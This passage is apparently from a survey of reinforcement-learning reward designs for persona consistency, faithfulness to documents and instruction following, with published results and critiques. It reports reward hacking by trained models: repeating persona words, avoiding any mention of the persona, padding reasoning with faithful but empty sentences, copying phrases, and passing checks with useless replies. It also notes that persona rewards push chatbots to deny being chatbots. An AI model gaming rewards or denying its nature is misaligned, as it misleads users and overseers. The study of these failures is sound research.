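Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out two weaknesses of the loss. It treats neutral and supported replies as equally good, and it penalises individual words when the fault lies in the whole sentence, which can make replies incoherent. In the real estate example, only "fifteen" is wrong, but the second sum also lowers the probability of every word around it.

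### Rewards for agreeing with a persona

Song and colleagues instead let the chatbot write its own replies and rewarded them with a classifier's entailment and contradiction probabilities:

R = 0.4 · naturalness + 0.6 · ( highest P_ent − highest P_con )

The highest values are over the sentences in the character's description. The naturalness score comes from a second classifier, trained alongside the chatbot to tell its replies from human ones. Mesgar and colleagues average over the n facts and count contradictions double:

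R₁ = (1/n) Σ P_ent − (2/n) Σ P_con

This table compares the consistency parts of the two rewards with a simple contradiction penalty. It assumes a character with five facts and a classifier that is always certain and correct.

| Reply | Average over facts | Highest values | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral towards every fact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supports one fact | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Supports one fact, contradicts another | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
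| Supports three facts, contradicts another | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |

Unlike the simple penalty, both published rewards give the policy an incentive to talk about its character. But they also let supported facts offset a contradiction. Under the averaged reward, for example, a reply with three correct facts and one false one scores higher than a harmless greeting.

In Song and colleagues' experiment, contradictory replies fell from 12.1% to 5.6%, and replies that followed from the description rose from 13.2% to 19.1%. They measured these changes with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward. They could not confirm the difference with human judges, who found most of the sampled replies neutral.

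Mesgar and colleagues collected human judgements from seven people on 100 samples. After training, contradictory replies fell from 17.7% to 14.0%, and consistent ones rose from 43.7% to 52.7%. The training also introduced new errors, with the retrained model giving a contradictory reply in about 15% of the cases where the original model's reply had been consistent.

Shea and Yu avoided both the noisy classifier and the cost of generating new replies. They matched the human labels in Dialogue NLI to Persona-Chat conversations, which produced about 42,000 replies with a reward of +1 for supporting the persona or −1 for contradicting it. Neutral replies would have had a reward of zero, so they left them out. Each reply then changes the model in proportion to

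weight × reward × (the direction that makes the reply more probable)

The weight corrects for training on replies written by people rather than the policy. One version, GOLD, weights every reply by its probability under the policy. The other, VaRMI, does this only for contradictory replies. It gives supported replies a weight of 1, so the policy simply imitates them.

### Bland replies and recited personas

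The side effects depend on which part of the reward dominates. Mesgar and colleagues' full reward adds three terms to the consistency score: similarity to the last message, fluency as measured by a language model, and a penalty for repeated words. They also trained a policy on each term alone.

| Reward | Supports persona | Neutral | Contradicts persona | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 34.0% | 64.6% | 1.4% | 36.2% |
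| Similarity to last message only | 12.2% | 86.3% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Fluency only | 0.5% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 12.2% |
| No repetition only | 3.5% | 95.9% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| All four | 14.1% | 84.5% | 1.3% | 9.6% |

The policy with the fewest contradictions was trained without a reward for consistency. It learned to write fluent replies that almost never mentioned its character, which Mesgar and colleagues call a trivial way to avoid contradiction. A developer who looked only at the contradiction rate would have chosen this policy.

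The consistency reward alone produced the opposite problem. A character described as liking hunting answered both "how are you doing?" and "do you have any hobbies?" with the word "hunting" repeated five times. Another brought every subject back to repairing airplanes. Like the policy that ended its stories at wedding parties, these policies had learned to produce text that scored well whatever the other person said.

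Song and colleagues found a similar loss of quality with the consistency reward alone. The variety of word pairs in the replies fell by 37% and fluency worsened. Adding the naturalness reward made the replies more varied and fluent than the original model's, and reduced contradictions further. A model can therefore become more consistent without losing fluency if the reward covers both. However, neither reward depends on the other person's message, because the naturalness classifier is given only the reply. Only the rounds of ordinary imitation that Song and colleagues mixed into the training tied replies to the message.

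Shea and Yu applied their method to BlenderBot 3, a 3-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta, and had 30 people talk to each version to test how this feels to users. They also rebuilt Song and colleagues' method on the same chatbot for the automatic test, in which each model ranked 31 possible replies.

| Version | Ranked a contradictory reply first | Conversation quality (1 to 5) | Fits its persona (1 to 5) |
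|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 30.6% | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| With Song and colleagues' method | 31.2% | not tested | not tested |
| With GOLD | 19.9% | 2.77 | 4.30 |
| With VaRMI | 20.3% | 3.33 | 3.97 |

People found the GOLD version the most consistent but enjoyed talking to it the least. Several complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead. VaRMI improved consistency less but didn't lower quality, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. With 30 people per version, though, the small difference in quality between VaRMI and the original is weak evidence of an improvement. Song and colleagues' method failed here, which suggests that gains on a weak early model may not carry over to a better one.

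A persona reward has another drawback. Shea and Yu note that it encourages a chatbot to deny being a chatbot, because admitting it would almost certainly contradict the persona.

### Consistency over long conversations

Later work uses a language model as the judge in place of an entailment classifier. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, train models to play a therapy patient, a student and a chat partner. Developers use such simulated people to test and train other AI systems, and a common failure is that a depressed patient becomes cheerful after a few turns. The researchers measure three kinds of consistency, where J is 1 if the judge finds two texts consistent and 0 if not, and T is the number of lines the character speaks:

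prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σ_t J(persona, line t)

line-to-line = (1/(T−1)) Σ_t≥2 min_i<t J(line i, line t)

Taking the minimum means a line scores 0 if it conflicts with any earlier line. For the third measure, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, and the model answers them at each point in the conversation. The score is the share of answers that match the persona.

The second measure, line-to-line consistency, can be misleading. For two of the three models Abdulhai and colleagues tested, it rose as conversations got longer, while prompt-to-line consistency fell. They suggest that lines which have drifted from the persona tend to agree with each other. For example, a patient who abruptly recovers and stays cheerful would score well on line-to-line consistency.

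They therefore used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, scoring every line it generated. The table compares the trained model with the original, a model trained to imitate the collected conversations, and one trained with KTO, which learns from a fixed set of lines labelled good or bad.

| Role | Original | Imitation | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
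| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Therapy patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The abstract reports that inconsistency fell by over 55%, but the scores in the table imply falls of 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. The 55% figure probably comes from the chat partner's consistency score, which rose by 58.5%. Imitation worked just as well as PPO for that role, so the evidence for reinforcement learning comes from the other two. After training, the patient's consistency still fell as conversations got longer, from 0.95 at 10 lines to 0.88 at 60, but the original model's fell further, from 0.74 to 0.57.

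Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.97 as a chat partner but only 0.64 as a patient, slightly below the original 8-billion-parameter model. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes models cheerful, which conflicts with playing someone who is depressed.

The same judge supplied the reward and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning its scoring habits. Some of its verdicts also don't make sense. In one published conversation, the judge wrote that a student's question about synapses fitted the persona, then labelled it a contradiction. It also marked a patient with imposter syndrome as inconsistent for fearing that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down.

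The trained chat model followed general instructions about as well as the original, with a length-controlled win rate of 22.5% against 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2. In conversation, another language model gave the trained patient only 50% for engagement and 35% for informativeness, compared with 84% and 72% for the chat partner. Abdulhai and colleagues published no such ratings for the untrained models, so the training may not be the cause of these low scores. They also acknowledge that the reward may penalise justified change, such as a patient who gradually responds to therapy.

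### Assigning blame for a late contradiction

A contradiction that the judge marks often began in an earlier line. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, the persona is Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works at a brewery. The model playing him says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The other speaker asks about a difficult rescue, and Ethan describes one. The judge marks both lines as inconsistent, although the second is a natural answer to a question that the first led to.

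Reinforcement learning can pass part of a later penalty back to earlier lines. It does this by training on the return, the sum of the current reward and later ones, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ:

G_t = r_t + γ r_t+1 + γ² r_t+2 + …

If γ is 0.95 and line 20 incurs a penalty of 1, the return of line 19 falls by 0.95 and that of line 1 by 0.38. This assigns blame crudely, since a harmless line just before the contradiction gets more of it than the distant line that caused the contradiction. These misplaced penalties average out only over many conversations.

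PPO's extra network makes this more precise by estimating the expected return, V, at each point in the conversation:

advantage of line t = r_t + γ V(after line t) − V(before line t)

Suppose γ is 1 and the network predicts a total penalty of 0.1 from the rest of a conversation. The character then invents a childhood in a place it will probably describe wrongly later, and the predicted penalty rises to 0.5. That line gets an advantage of −0.4, although it contradicts nothing yet. Lines that leave the prediction unchanged get 0. When a later line contradicts the story and incurs a penalty of 1, its advantage is −0.5 because the network had already predicted half of the penalty. This depends on the network learning which inventions are risky, which is hard when the contradiction comes much later.

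The same difficulty arises within a single reply, because a classifier can only score a complete reply. Song and colleagues estimate the value of each word by having the chatbot finish the partial reply five times and averaging the rewards. Mesgar and colleagues train a network to predict the final reward at each word.

A fixed persona reduces the problem, because a judge can check each line against it immediately. When two of the model's own lines conflict, it is less clear which to penalise. The line-to-line measure always penalises the later one. In Ethan's case, a reward based on that measure would encourage the model to keep describing rescues, since returning to the brewery would contradict what Ethan had already said.

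### Consistency rewards for stories

In a story, the model creates most of the facts that later text must respect. Wan and Chen (2026) argue in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the work of staying consistent therefore grows faster than the story's length. Stories also contain legitimate contradictions, and Wan and Chen instruct their judge to exempt lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language and established supernatural rules. Some failures involve no contradictory sentence. In their tests of 100,000-word stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, abandoned plot threads were the most common type of error.

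Several recent rewards for stories measure consistency only as part of something broader. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a reward model that writes an analysis of a continuation before comparing it with another. The analysis covers originality, emotional engagement, and agreement with the characters and the outline. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) rewards short retellings for a complete and logical structure, and reports that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did better with this reward than with imitation. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) rewards a model's planning notes for making the real next chapter of a book more probable, without checking for contradictions.

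Wan and Chen test a consistency reward more directly. Their system writes a story one chapter at a time and keeps structured notes on the characters, past events and unresolved promises. Many late contradictions start in a system's notes. In one story by a system that rewrote a plain summary after each chapter, a magic stone sang in chapters 2 and 3. In the summary, the singing gradually became "pulsing" and "humming". Chapter 8 then described a new song as the first since an earlier point in the story, contradicting chapters 2 and 3.

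They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to write the next chapter of partly finished stories and update the notes. If the chapter was within 20% of its target length, the reward was

R = ¼ · consistency with earlier chapters + ¼ · writing quality + ½ · accuracy of the notes

and otherwise it was zero. Since each training episode covers one chapter, the model is never penalised for a contradiction that the chapter causes later. The reward for accurate notes partly makes up for this, because it penalises a bad note immediately, before it can mislead a later chapter.

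After 48 training steps, contradictions in 10,000-word stories fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words, and the quality score rose from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10. Judging by that score, the consistency gain didn't come from duller writing. But this was a single run tested on 20 prompts, and contradictions rose to 16.8 after 16 steps before falling, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Wan and Chen don't claim any improvement for longer stories. It is also unclear how much the consistency term contributed, since it made up only a quarter of the reward.

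Better notes and a stronger model reduced contradictions more than this training did. In the same system at the same length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 6.4 contradictions per 10,000 words without extra training. In 100,000-word stories, it made 7.2 with the structured notes and 11.8 with a plain summary.

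## Rewarding answers that keep to supplied documents

Many prompts supply documents and ask a question about them. If the question has a short, definite answer, a program can compare the model's answer with a reference. This takes less work than judging every sentence of a summary or a story, but the resulting outcome-only reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. The model can answer from memory without using the documents, or guess and then invent support for the guess.

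For example, one question is whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born first. According to the documents, Ringo Lam, who directed *Wild City*, was born in 1955, and Henri Colpi, who directed *Codine*, was born in 1921. A model that guesses will be right half the time, and when it is, an outcome-only reward will reinforce everything it wrote, including any dates it made up.

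The example comes from *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), whose method, FaithRL, rewards each sentence of the model's reasoning separately. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a quite different method with the same name, which sets the size of the rewards based on how often the model was right and wrong before training.

### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

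Nie and colleagues measured the problem in small models that write out their reasoning before answering. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the documents supported each sentence. The researchers also identified the key steps in each piece of reasoning. They masked sentences to find the one that the answer depended on most, then the one that sentence depended on, and so on back to the documents. The table shows results on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

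| Model | Answer supported | All reasoning supported | All key steps supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 67.4% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 92.0% | 28.4% | 52.9% |

The figures for all reasoning reflect a strict standard, since one unsupported sentence makes a long passage fail. But even the key steps were fully supported much less often than the answers.

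To test whether an unsupported step matters when the answer is right, the researchers took correct answers with unsupported reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions that exploited the same mistakes. The models got 59% and 49% of these wrong. These rates are close to a worst case, because for each example the researchers kept whichever of five new questions the model failed most often.

They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. On NewsQA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became better supported during training while its reasoning became less so. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of supported answers also fell, from 90.1% to 81.8% across five test sets. Gui and colleagues found that outcome-only training didn't meaningfully improve a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning. Rewarding only correct answers evidently doesn't make the reasoning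 better supported, though it may not always make it worse.

### Documents that disagree with the model's memory

An outcome-only reward can distinguish reading from remembering if the two lead to different answers. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this idea in their CANOE method, described in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*. They took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each one. In half of the 10,000 training examples, they first replaced the true answer with a similar but false one, so a model that answers these questions from memory earns no reward.

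The other half used true facts. In 2,000 examples the passage stated the answer directly, in another 2,000 the model had to combine up to four facts, and in 1,000 it had to find the relevant passage among several.

The accuracy reward worked for short answers but made long ones much worse. The model learned to copy a few words from the passage whatever the task. When asked to summarise an article about a comedy club, it wrote only "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o rated the quality of the model's long responses at 23.5 out of 100 on average, down from 64.3 before training. An automatic check for unsupported statements could not catch this problem, because the copied phrases were supported by the passage.

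Si and colleagues therefore have the model write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer. The reward is

R = R_acc + R_proxy + R_format

and each part is 0 or 1. R_acc checks the short answer against the reference, and R_format checks that the response has the three required sections. For R_proxy, the program removes the original passage, puts the long answer in its place and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns the point if it leads the model to the correct short answer. "Super Mario originated from Japan" would pass this test for a question about the character's country of origin, while a vague paragraph about video games should fail.

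R_proxy is a rather weak check on faithfulness. If the long answer also gave an invented date for the first Mario game, the model would still reply "Japan" and the answer would earn full reward. Copying the whole passage would also pass. The researchers tried adding a length reward to discourage such copying, but this did not significantly change performance.

The results were nevertheless good. The first three rows of the table give the share of responses containing the right answer, and the last two give the share in which a classifier found every statement supported.

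| Test | Llama-3, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on altered documents (ConFiQA) | 58.2 → 80.9 | 61.0 → 75.2 | 47.3 → 87.4 |
| Multiple choice on altered documents (FaithEval) | 52.0 → 74.6 | 56.1 → 70.5 | 51.6 → 67.4 |
| Questions on retrieved passages (FollowRAG) | 44.8 → 51.7 | 45.3 → 50.2 | 51.2 → 54.6 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 64.2 → 74.4 | 63.4 → 72.4 | 68.2 → 75.7 |
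| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 → 64.9 | 61.2 → 65.2 | 63.4 → 68.4 |

The gains were largest on altered documents, which closely resemble half of the training data, and smallest on retrieved passages, which are often noisy and don't always contain the answer. The results on summaries and long answers are better evidence that the training generalises, since the models had trained only on questions with short answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples made Llama's summaries slightly worse, so the improvement came from the reward and not just the data.

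Si and colleagues report that their models beat GPT-4o on average over 11 test sets. Much of this lead comes from the altered documents. GPT-4o still did better than the 8-billion-parameter model on long answers and on news summaries (80.7% against 74.4%).

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

CANOE never checks the reasoning itself. Nie and colleagues do this with a classifier that compares each sentence of the reasoning with the documents. The reward for a sentence depends on the final answer too:

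| Final answer | Sentence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | −1 |
| Right | Unsupported | −1 |
| Right | Supported | +1, less a penalty for adding nothing new |

The penalty exists because models learned to exploit the reward. When answering the question about the two directors, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stated at least six times that Colpi directed *Codine* and Lam directed *Wild City*, adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both birth years but never compared them. Almost every sentence was faithful to the documents, but most did not help answer the question.

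To discourage this, the program finds the earlier sentence most similar in meaning to the current one. If the similarity is above 0.9, the reward falls by

0.2 × (number of times the reasoning has returned to that earlier sentence)

with a floor of zero. The first restatement of a sentence therefore earns 0.8, the second 0.6 and the fifth nothing. There is a loophole, since a restatement that resembles the previous restatement more than the original starts a new count. A separate penalty applies to repeated strings of words.

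The method also creates direct comparisons between good and bad steps. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts off the reasoning just before it and has the model continue from there. If the original version earns R and the new one R′, their shared opening in effect receives the average, (R + R′)/2. The new continuation receives that average plus (R′ − R)/2, and the old one receives the average minus the same amount. For instance, if R is −1 and R′ is +1, the opening gets 0, the old continuation gets −1 and the new one gets +1.

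The researchers trained on 8,000 questions and tested on five sets. The table gives average results, with accuracy measured by word overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Outcome-only GRPO | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | Answers supported | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Answers supported | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
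| | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Answers supported | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

The reasoning improved more than the answers did. On NewsQA, when the final answer was right, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 8.3% to 5.4% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. When the answer was wrong, it fell from 40.6% to 13.9% in the smaller model and from 19.7% to 11.5% in the larger. Qwen3-32B judged the sentences, rather than the classifier that supplied the reward, so the models had not simply learned to satisfy that classifier.

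Most of the gain in supported answers depended on rewriting faulty continuations. Without this step, the share of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers that were supported fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely more than before training. Removing the penalty for empty steps lowered it only to 77.9%.

Nie and colleagues also tested the trained models on questions that GPT-5.2 had built from the untrained models' mistakes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave supported answers to 40.5% of them before training, 52.9% after outcome-only training and 65.5% after training with step rewards. The researchers present this as evidence that outcome-only rewards do harm, but outcome-only training raised the share of supported answers. That improvement is hard to interpret because they had selected questions that the untrained model failed. The comparison between the two trained models is fairer, and it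 favours step rewards.

### Setting the reward from the starting error rates

A model that can't find an answer in the documents should say so. Under a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, admitting ignorance on an answerable question earns no more than a wrong guess, and a guess might be right. Gui and colleagues change this balance. Let x₀ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before training and y₀ the share that it answers wrongly. The reward is then

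- +y₀ for a correct response, which includes declining an unanswerable question
- 0 for declining a question that the documents do answer
- −x₀ for a wrong answer

The average reward is y₀ · P(correct) − x₀ · P(wrong). The untrained model scores zero, and a policy scores above zero only if its ratio of correct to wrong responses has improved.

The formula also determines when a guess is worthwhile. On an answerable question, a model with probability p of being right gains on average from answering if

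p · y₀ − (1 − p) · x₀ > 0, which means p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with 54.1% of its responses correct and 32.8% wrong. At those rates, it should answer only when it is more than 62% likely to be right. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started with 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong. Its threshold is 78%, because the reward requires more confidence from a model that makes fewer mistakes.

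A second mechanism divides the credit among the steps. A large language model checks each step against the evidence that the dataset lists as necessary for the answer. Training then makes only the supported steps more likely if the response did better than its group's average, and only the unsupported steps less likely if it did worse. This keeps a lucky guess from reinforcing the bad reasoning behind it, and a mistake at the end from penalizing the good steps before it.

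Nie and colleagues would give −1 to every step in both cases except the supported steps that led to the right answer. Their harsher rule gives a model more reason to write safe but empty sentences. Gui and colleagues, however, need datasets in which someone has already marked the necessary evidence.

They trained on MuSiQue and tested on MuSiQue and two other datasets. In each dataset, some questions were unanswerable because a necessary document was missing. The table shows their results averaged over the three datasets.

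| Model and training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 56.2% | 29.1% | 68.4% |
| Llama, outcome-only GRPO | 80.2% | 13.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama, Gui and colleagues | 77.0% | 11.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen, untrained | 49.3% | 18.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen, outcome-only GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen, Gui and colleagues | 70.7% | 8.7% | 94.1% |

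The method produced fewer wrong answers than outcome-only training, partly because it led models to decline more often. On answerable questions, the Qwen model gave 7.5 percentage points fewer wrong answers but also 7.5 points fewer correct ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Both trained versions were much better than the untrained model.

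The new reward weights reduced wrong answers more than the step checks did. For the Qwen model, the overall rate of wrong answers was 14.4% with outcome-only training, 8.8% with the new weights alone, 12.0% with the step checks alone and 7.3% with both. The step checks also improved the reasoning, with the share of supported steps rising from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. However, this share was measured with the same kind of check that guided the training, so some of the rise may reflect the checker's biases.

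### Keeping the ability to write creatively

Training a model to stick to supplied documents can damage its other writing. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a single reward model that marks every passage in a response that the document doesn't support, and also picks the better of two pieces of creative writing. They trained it from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using responses with unsupported passages marked and pairs of creative texts with the preferred one labelled.

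When training the policy, they combine its two judgements in a gated reward:

R = 1 + writing score, if the reward model marks no passage

R = −(length of marked passages / length of response), otherwise

A response with a tenth of its text marked gets a reward of −0.1. Removing that tenth would raise the reward by at least 1.1 if the writing score is not negative, while cutting the marked share from a half to a tenth raises it by only 0.4. The reward therefore strongly favors removing the last unsupported detail. The policy can also reduce the penalty by surrounding an invented detail with more text, although this doesn't open the gate.

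Creative writing fell from 95% of the data at the start of training to 5% at the end, with document tasks making up the rest. The table compares this method with simpler rewards on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last two columns are scores from a language-model judge on prompts that the policy had not trained on.

| Reward | Summaries with unsupported text | Answers with unsupported text | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
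|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Support only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Rewarding support alone nearly halved the creative writing score, and rewarding writing alone more than tripled the share of summaries with unsupported text. HARPO avoids both problems, but a plain average of the two rewards did about as well on answers and creative writing.

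The order of the data seems to matter at least as much as the gate. When Yu and colleagues kept the gate but mixed the two kinds of data at random, 4.09% of summaries had unsupported text, slightly more than with the plain average. The data used last in training had the strongest influence. Reversing the order, so that creative writing came last, raised the share of summaries with unsupported text to 9.64% and the creative writing score to 34.30.

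Each experiment was run only once, and the reward model used in training also scored the results. In a separate test against human labels, it missed about two in five of the summaries with unsupported text, so the true rates of unsupported text are probably higher than those in the table. The creative writing scores come from separate prompts, so they show that the model can still write stories but don't show whether its document-based answers became more creative.

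### Gains across models and tasks

A model's initial performance predicted its gains better than its size did. Step rewards raised the share of supported answers by 13.6 percentage points in the weakest of Nie and colleagues' three models, but by only 2.2 and 1.3 points in the others. HARPO reduced unsupported summaries by 64% to 85% in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. On altered documents, CANOE most improved its largest model, which had started with the lowest score.

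Without such training, larger models don't reliably follow documents better than smaller ones. Si and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models that hadn't had this training on the altered documents in ConFiQA. The models gave the document's answer 61% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 47% at 14 billion, 66% at 32 billion and 52% at 72 billion. A bigger model has more knowledge that can conflict with the document.

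Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to tasks outside the training data. CANOE's training examples were short and in English, yet the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on summaries of Chinese meetings rose from 42.2 to 65.2. With Nie and colleagues' step rewards, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 75.6% to 85.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 71.8% to 78.4% on the harder MATH-500. Outcome-only training on the same questions raised the GSM8K score to 79.2% and left the MATH-500 score at 71.8%.

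Gui and colleagues also tested their method on mathematics and reported 86.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.3% after outcome-only training. They gave no score for the untrained model, so their method may have improved its reasoning or may only have harmed it less than outcome-only training did. None of this work covers long conversations or tool use.

### When the document is wrong

If a supplied document contains an error, a model can't be both faithful to it and right about the world. When this happens in CANOE's training data, the reward favours the document. The trained models still answered factual questions about as well as before when given no document, so the training had changed which source they relied on rather than erasing what they knew.

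Test scores on altered documents are therefore ambiguous. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the FaithEval questions correctly with no document, but when given a document with a false answer, it chose that answer only 47.5% of the time. Si and colleagues count the 47.5% as a failure of faithfulness, though a user who wanted the truth would prefer the model to reject the false answer.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, designed a reward that favours the truth. For each sentence of an answer, their reward model decides whether the documents support it, reasons about what this implies, and then decides whether the sentence is true. The model was trained on about 93,000 sentences from answers to search-engine queries, which annotators labelled by checking the facts against other sources.

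In the opening example, a document states that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and the answer claims that George Orwell wrote it in 1949, although he had written it by 1948. The document is correct, and the error comes from treating the publication date as the date of writing. A strict entailment check would also catch it, so the example doesn't show why a reward needs to use information beyond the document. An example with an outdated document would show this better.

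During the reward model's own reinforcement learning, the reward for each sentence is

r = c + 0.5 · f

where c scores its verdict on truth and f its verdict on faithfulness. When the reward model then trains a policy, only the verdict on truth counts, together with a preference score for usefulness. Faithfulness helps the reward model reach its verdict but earns the policy nothing.

Suppose a document states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the prompt asks for the capital. If the checkers make no mistakes, three of these designs would treat the possible answers as follows:

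| Answer | CANOE | HARPO | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | Full reward | Passes the gate | Penalised as false |
| "Canberra." | Format point only | Penalised as unsupported | Rewarded as true |
| "The document says Sydney, but the capital is Canberra." | Uncertain | Penalised for the second half | Rewarded as true |

The third answer is probably the most useful, but only the last design clearly rewards it. Under CANOE, the result depends on which city the model gives as its short answer and which one it picks after rereading its long answer. If the reference answer were "Canberra", Nie and colleagues' reward could give conflicting signals, rewarding the answer while the classifier penalised the reasoning that led to it.

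In their tests, Gui and colleagues mostly avoid a related conflict, in which the model knows an answer that the documents lack. They removed documents from two of their test sets to make questions unanswerable, then discarded any question that a Qwen model could still answer correctly in 32 attempts. Declining was therefore nearly always the right response for that model. For a model that knows the answer, the same reward would count a correct reply as an error.

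Rewarding truth is harder because the reward model must contain the relevant facts. Ma and colleagues' reward model detected false sentences only slightly better than one trained without the faithfulness step, with F1 scores (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.34 and 0.32. Using it to train a 32-billion-parameter policy still improved the answers. On 94 difficult search queries, the number of answers with no false sentence rose from 48 to 50 with this reward alone and to 59 with the usefulness score added. On 100 questions from a Chinese dataset, it rose from 66 to 84 with this reward alone and to 86 with both. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Ma and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy to be faithful to the documents, so these results don't show how much being free to disagree with them helped.

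The better design depends on what the user wants from the documents. Nie and colleagues instructed the model in their prompts to answer only from the knowledge provided, so correcting the document would violate those instructions. People who type a question into a search engine haven't chosen the documents and usually want a true answer. A model that serves both kinds of user needs a reward that changes with the instructions in the prompt.

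## Rewarding compliance with each instruction in the prompt

A response may follow some of a prompt's instructions and ignore others, and a single score for overall quality doesn't show which. Developers can instead turn each prompt into a list of requirements, check the response against each one and combine the results into a reward. This makes the reward depend on the prompt by design. It covers only the listed requirements, though, and a policy can often pass a check without doing what the user wanted.

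### From a prompt to a score

Suppose a user writes, "Write a note to my neighbour Priya. Thank her for feeding the cat, ask her to put the spare key through the letterbox, keep it under 60 words and don't use exclamation marks." A language model first rewrites the prompt as four yes-or-no questions and gives each a weight for its importance, say 100 for the thanks, 80 for the key, 60 for the length and 40 for the punctuation. A program can answer the last two questions by counting words and searching for exclamation marks. The other two need a judge, because there are many ways to thank somebody. If sᵢ is 1 when the response meets requirement i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight, a common formula for the reward is

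R = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The table compares this with two simpler designs.

| Response | Requirements met | Weighted score | All or nothing | Code checks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-word note that does everything | All four | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A 75-word note that is otherwise fine | All but length | 0.79 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Okay." | Length and punctuation | 0.36 | 0 | 1.0 |

If these responses formed a GRPO group and only the code checks set the reward, the useless response "Okay." would get an advantage of +0.71, the same as the good note, and the slightly long note would get −1.41. Training would then make "Okay." more likely and the slightly long note less likely.

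### Constraints that a program can check

Using code to check compliance became standard with IFEval, a benchmark from 2023. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as about 540 instructions with 25 types of constraint, covering length, capital letters, formats like JSON and so on. A short program verifies each type, and the same program can supply a reward. *VerIF* (2025) found that two models' scores on IFEval rose by more than 20% when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. The models could already produce correct responses, which reinforcement learning could make more frequent.

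By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained them on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They built IFBench, a benchmark with 300 prompts and 58 other types, such as writing two statements for every question or making every nth word French. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

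The researchers then tested how well training on some constraints carries over to others. They took prompts from a public dataset, added constraints from IFEval and from 29 other types, and trained with GRPO, using the code checks as the reward. None of the constraint types used in training appear in IFBench.

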